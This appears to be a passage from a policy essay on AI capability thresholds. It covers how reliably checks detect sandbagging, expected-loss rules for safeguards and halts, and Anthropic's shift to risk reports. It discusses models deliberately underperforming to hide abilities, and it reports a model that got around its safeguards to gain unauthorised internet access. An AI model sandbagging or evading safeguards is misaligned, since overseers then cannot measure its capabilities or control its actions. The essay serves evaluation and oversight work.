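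The measured detection rates could in principle err in the other direction, because a model that sandbagged only occasionally and with little planning might be easier to catch than one that skilled researchers built to sandbag. The rates are still useful, since a method that misses crude sandbagging is unlikely to catch subtle sandbagging.

### How much a clean result is worth

The power of a check is the chance that it detects sandbagging when the model is sandbagging. Unless the power is known, "we found no sandbagging" could mean that the model wasn't sandbagging or that the check was too weak to detect it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is sandbagging, and uses a check with a 10% false alarm rate.

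| Power of the check | Chance of sandbagging after a clean result | Chance of sandbagging after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 35% | 7.4% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a test has 90% power to detect sandbagging, a clean result is good evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. At 35%, the power of the person-fit test against uniform sandbagging, a clean result barely changes the developer's view. At 10%, which equals the false alarm rate, the developer learns nothing from it.

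In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for things that could invalidate a result, such as shortcuts in the scoring and refusals that obscure what a model can do. For sandbagging, a reader also needs to know what the check would have missed. Evaluators might state, for example, that the check would have caught a loss of ten points or more nine times out of ten if the model held back on every item, and that this estimate comes from models instructed to hold back this way.

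A developer could estimate the power for its own model by planting transcripts of deliberate underperformance. Someone other than the reviewers would instruct the same model to score ten points lower on a biology test, delete the instruction from 50 of the resulting transcripts, and mix them with the real ones before the review. If the reviewers found 20 of the 50, the power for that kind of transcript would be about 40%, with a 95% interval from roughly 28% to 54%. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to measure how many the screeners notice.

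## Choosing a decision rule when the measurement is uncertain

Even with good tests and several checks for sandbagging, a developer usually ends up with only a probability that its model has crossed a capability threshold. It then has to decide what to do if that probability is 5%, 20% or 60%. More testing can change the probability but can't show how high is too high, because that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

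### Comparing expected losses

Decision theorists usually answer this by comparing average losses. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would avert if it is, and C their cost. Going without safeguards loses p × H on average, so the developer should apply them when:

p × H > C

Dividing by H gives p > C / H. If the harm averted is 50 times the cost, any probability above 2% is enough to justify the safeguards. H includes only harm that the safeguards would prevent, so if attackers can evade a filter half the time, its H is half that of a perfect filter.

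The rule also shows where to set the operating cut. In an earlier example, the cut score was 0.80, the standard error was 0.05, and a model's true score had a 30% chance of being 0.82 and a 70% chance of being 0.70. For that model, Bayes' rule converts each required probability into a score.

| Harm averted, as a multiple of cost | Probability needed | Act on any score above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.70 |
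| 10 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 0.81 |

At a ratio of 50, a model with a true score of 0.70 would get unnecessary safeguards about half the time, but the policy would still be right. One test can also have several operating cuts, with light precautions starting at 0.70 and more burdensome ones at 0.78.

### When the required step is a halt

Some safeguards are fairly cheap. Anthropic, for example, found that it could introduce its ASL-3 protections on its own at reasonable cost. Halting scaling costs more and may prevent less harm.

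Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival soon releases an equally capable model, attackers can use that one instead.

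Suppose a halt costs ten times as much as safeguards. The ratio of harm averted to cost then falls from 50 to 5, and the probability of danger needed to justify a halt rises from 2% to 20%. If the halt averts only a fifth of the harm because of rivals' models, the ratio falls to 1, and the halt would do no better than break even, even if the model were certain to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that a pause by one developer could even make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

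If all the leading developers stopped together, the ratio would rise again, because attackers would have no substitute and no developer would fall behind the others. But each would need to know that the others had stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes Anthropic's proposal for such a pause, which would require a credible way to show that labs had slowed. The article also quotes a mathematician who doubted that the company was sincere.

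A short halt may cost less than these numbers indicate. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, and investors might react differently to a halt with no end date.

The decision also depends on whose losses count. A developer bears most of the loss from its own halt, while most of the harm from failing to halt would fall on other people. If the total harm would be 50 times the loss from halting, a developer that counts only a tenth of the harm uses a ratio of 5. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on the evidence, apply the same rule and reach opposite decisions.

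### When experts disagree about the harm

Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that AI developers lack such data, may face new kinds of failure, and struggle to model how society would respond. It treats capability thresholds as a compromise because developers can measure capability more easily than risk.

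The compromise hides the dispute about harm but doesn't resolve it. Suppose two experts agree that a model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold. One thinks that if it is, safeguards would prevent harm worth 50 times their cost, and so would apply them at a probability of 2%. The other thinks they would prevent harm worth five times their cost, and so would wait for 20%. Another biology test will help them agree on whether to apply safeguards only if it moves the probability below 2% or above 20%.

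Averaging the experts' estimates can let one extreme estimate decide the result. If nine experts say 5 and a tenth says 500, the average is 54.5 and the required probability is only 1.8%. The average is still the correct choice if each expert is equally likely to be right. Using the median would return the required probability to 20%, but it would ignore the tenth expert. A developer should at least show whether its decision changes between the two.

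### Acting when nobody can rule the capability out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards because they could not rule a capability out. When the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm, this practice comes close to the expected-loss rule, and the developer doesn't have to prove a danger that it can't safely demonstrate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) supports the general idea, warning that regulators who demand too much evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Its historical examples are the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation.

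"Cannot rule out" doesn't specify how small a probability counts as ruled out. Nobody can get the probability to zero, so a developer that takes the phrase literally would have to put safeguards on every model. A looser reading would let the developer choose the cutoff after seeing the results. Stating a figure in advance, such as 2%, would fix both problems.

The rule also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and other companies, but found that it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act when it was uncertain itself.

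### Early-warning levels

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels so that it has time to prepare. The gap has to cover both the error in the test and the progress that models make before the next one. Suppose models gain 0.02 a month on a test with a cut score of 0.80, the next assessment is six months away, and the developer wants a margin of 0.08 for random error. The alert threshold should be 0.60 (0.80 − 0.12 − 0.08). If the rate of progress doubles, the threshold should be 0.48, so an alert threshold set when progress was slower gives less warning than its designers intended.

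An alert need only trigger more testing and planning, so false alarms do fairly little harm. Choosing the gap between the alert and the threshold is difficult. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold. According to the policy's changelog, the company dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations could not support a precise one.

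In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Reaching that threshold would now prompt more testing instead of stricter safeguards, because the company had decided that the original level was not dangerous enough to need them. That decision may well have been right, but a developer that downgrades each early threshold as its models approach it will end up with no warning. Google DeepMind's option of moving an alert threshold after an alert carries the same risk. Outsiders can judge such a change better if the developer publishes its reasons before testing the next model.

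### Training compute as a trigger

A regulator could also require safeguards or tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This quantity has almost no measurement error, and a model can't lower it by answering badly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that more computing power has generally produced more capable models.

Training compute is only loosely related to capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match today's model in two years with a ninth of the compute. A fixed compute trigger would then miss the new model while still flagging large models with harmless abilities. It would also miss gains made after training, such as those from a better scaffold.

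Driver licensing follows a similar rule. A licensing office can check a learner's age with almost no error, but age is a poor measure of driving skill, so the office uses age to decide who may take the driving test and licenses those who pass. The Forum likewise thinks compute is at best a first filter. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms.

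### Anthropic's move to overall risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic gave preset thresholds less weight. It kept some but stopped promising in advance the full set of safeguards that each would require. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them.
- Governments had been slow to act on safety and had put competitiveness and growth first.
- One company probably could not meet the highest requirements alone. A report by RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

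Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Another reason for the change, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The new Risk Reports set out how a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. This is closer to expected loss than a capability threshold is, because it accounts for harm, safeguards and benefits. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.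 It also lists ways the case could fail, such as evaluation awareness being more common than the company believes. A critic can challenge one claim at a time, as Kane recommends.

Critics of the change argue that a flexible assessment is easier to bend than a rule. GovAI worried most about the loss of the commitment to pause, which it thought made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, whereas the company would face less outcry if it acknowledged high risk in a report and justified deployment anyway. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding reports like Anthropic's.

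Anthropic dropped its lower research threshold, which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It also dropped the accompanying promise to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Finally, it removed references to cyber operations, less than six months before OpenAI restricted work on Astra over that capability.

GovAI nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. The old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and GovAI had doubted that the company would ever pause. It preferred honesty about these constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. This is a good argument against a false promise, but weaker against a smaller one that Anthropic could keep. GovAI itself suggested requiring the board's approval for models above a certain capability, or a minimum budget for safety goals.

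### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 gives both sides some support. Early that month, the company said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold, and within days it declared the threshold met (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The declaration was cautious, but the company had defined the threshold itself and rewritten it in July.

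On 30 November, Anthropic announced the delay in pretraining. Constantin reports that it had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. It will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI had delayed training in September after a model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

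So a company can slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length and conditions of this delay itself, and it was under public pressure. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describes a statement led by the Center that criticised Anthropic's risk-taking and has more than 1,000 signatories. The statement came out the day before Anthropic's stock market launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

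Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that situation, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

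### Outside review

A developer that judges its own model has an interest in the result. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. For now, its policy requires a full outside review only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic's leaders and trustees judge whether those conditions hold, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can also request a review. A company could therefore avoid the mandatory review by not declaring that its model has crossed the threshold.

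Reviewers can find problems that readers of the public version can't, as METR did with Anthropic's August report, but how much they can find depends on the terms of the review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its later study of research acceleration, and could disclose whether its findings depended on the heavily redacted evidence.

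*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. An EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It proposes that evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its point about timing is sound.

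Closer access can make evaluators more dependent on the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose, and proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. A second opinion based on the same tests also shares their errors. If the developer's scaffold was too weak, a reviewer who reads only the report may agree with a wrong conclusion, so at least some reviewers need to run their own tests.

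### Do consequences belong to validity?

Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that judging a test's validity includes judging the consequences of using it. He was most concerned with harm caused by a flaw in the test. If the cars at a driving test centre had seats that didn't adjust for short drivers, short learners would fail more often, and that would be evidence that the marks partly depend on leg length.

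James Popham, another testing specialist, replied in 1997 that testers should study consequences but shouldn't call them part of validity. A mark can describe someone's driving accurately even if the licensing office misuses it. Borsboom's causal definition of validity also leaves out consequences.

For capability thresholds, both sides should agree that a consequence creates a validity problem when it changes the scores. For example, if the prospect of a halt leads to weaker elicitation or sandbagging, the score no longer reflects the model's ability.

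Messick's and Popham's views differ when a test has bad consequences even though its score is accurate. Suppose a correct finding leads one developer to halt, and a rival with weaker safeguards takes the lead. Someone who extends Messick's view to the whole gate would count this outcome against using the test to trigger a halt. Popham would say that the test was valid and the policy was bad. His distinction is useful because it lets evaluators report what a model can do without first deciding whether a halt is wise. But a developer runs both the test and the gate, so it is responsible for the consequences under either view.

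### What a published decision should report

To let an outsider judge a threshold decision, a developer should publish:

- the wording of the threshold, when the developer settled it, and any later changes with reasons
- each important score with its standard error, its cut score and the reason for that cut score
- the scaffolds, number of attempts and other elicitation used, and how much a better-equipped attacker might add
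- the checks for sandbagging, and how large a loss of performance they would probably have caught
- the estimated probability that the model has crossed the threshold, including individual judges' estimates from before they conferred
- the assumed harm and cost, and whether other plausible assumptions would change the decision
- what outside reviewers saw, who chose and paid them, and what the developer could veto or redact
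- the result that would have led to a different decision, and the date or amount of progress after which the developer will test again

Some of this would help attackers or competitors, so a developer may have to show the details only to reviewers, but it can nearly always publish the probability. If Anthropic's August report had included one, for example, readers would have known how close its finding on the research threshold was without learning how the company trains its models.
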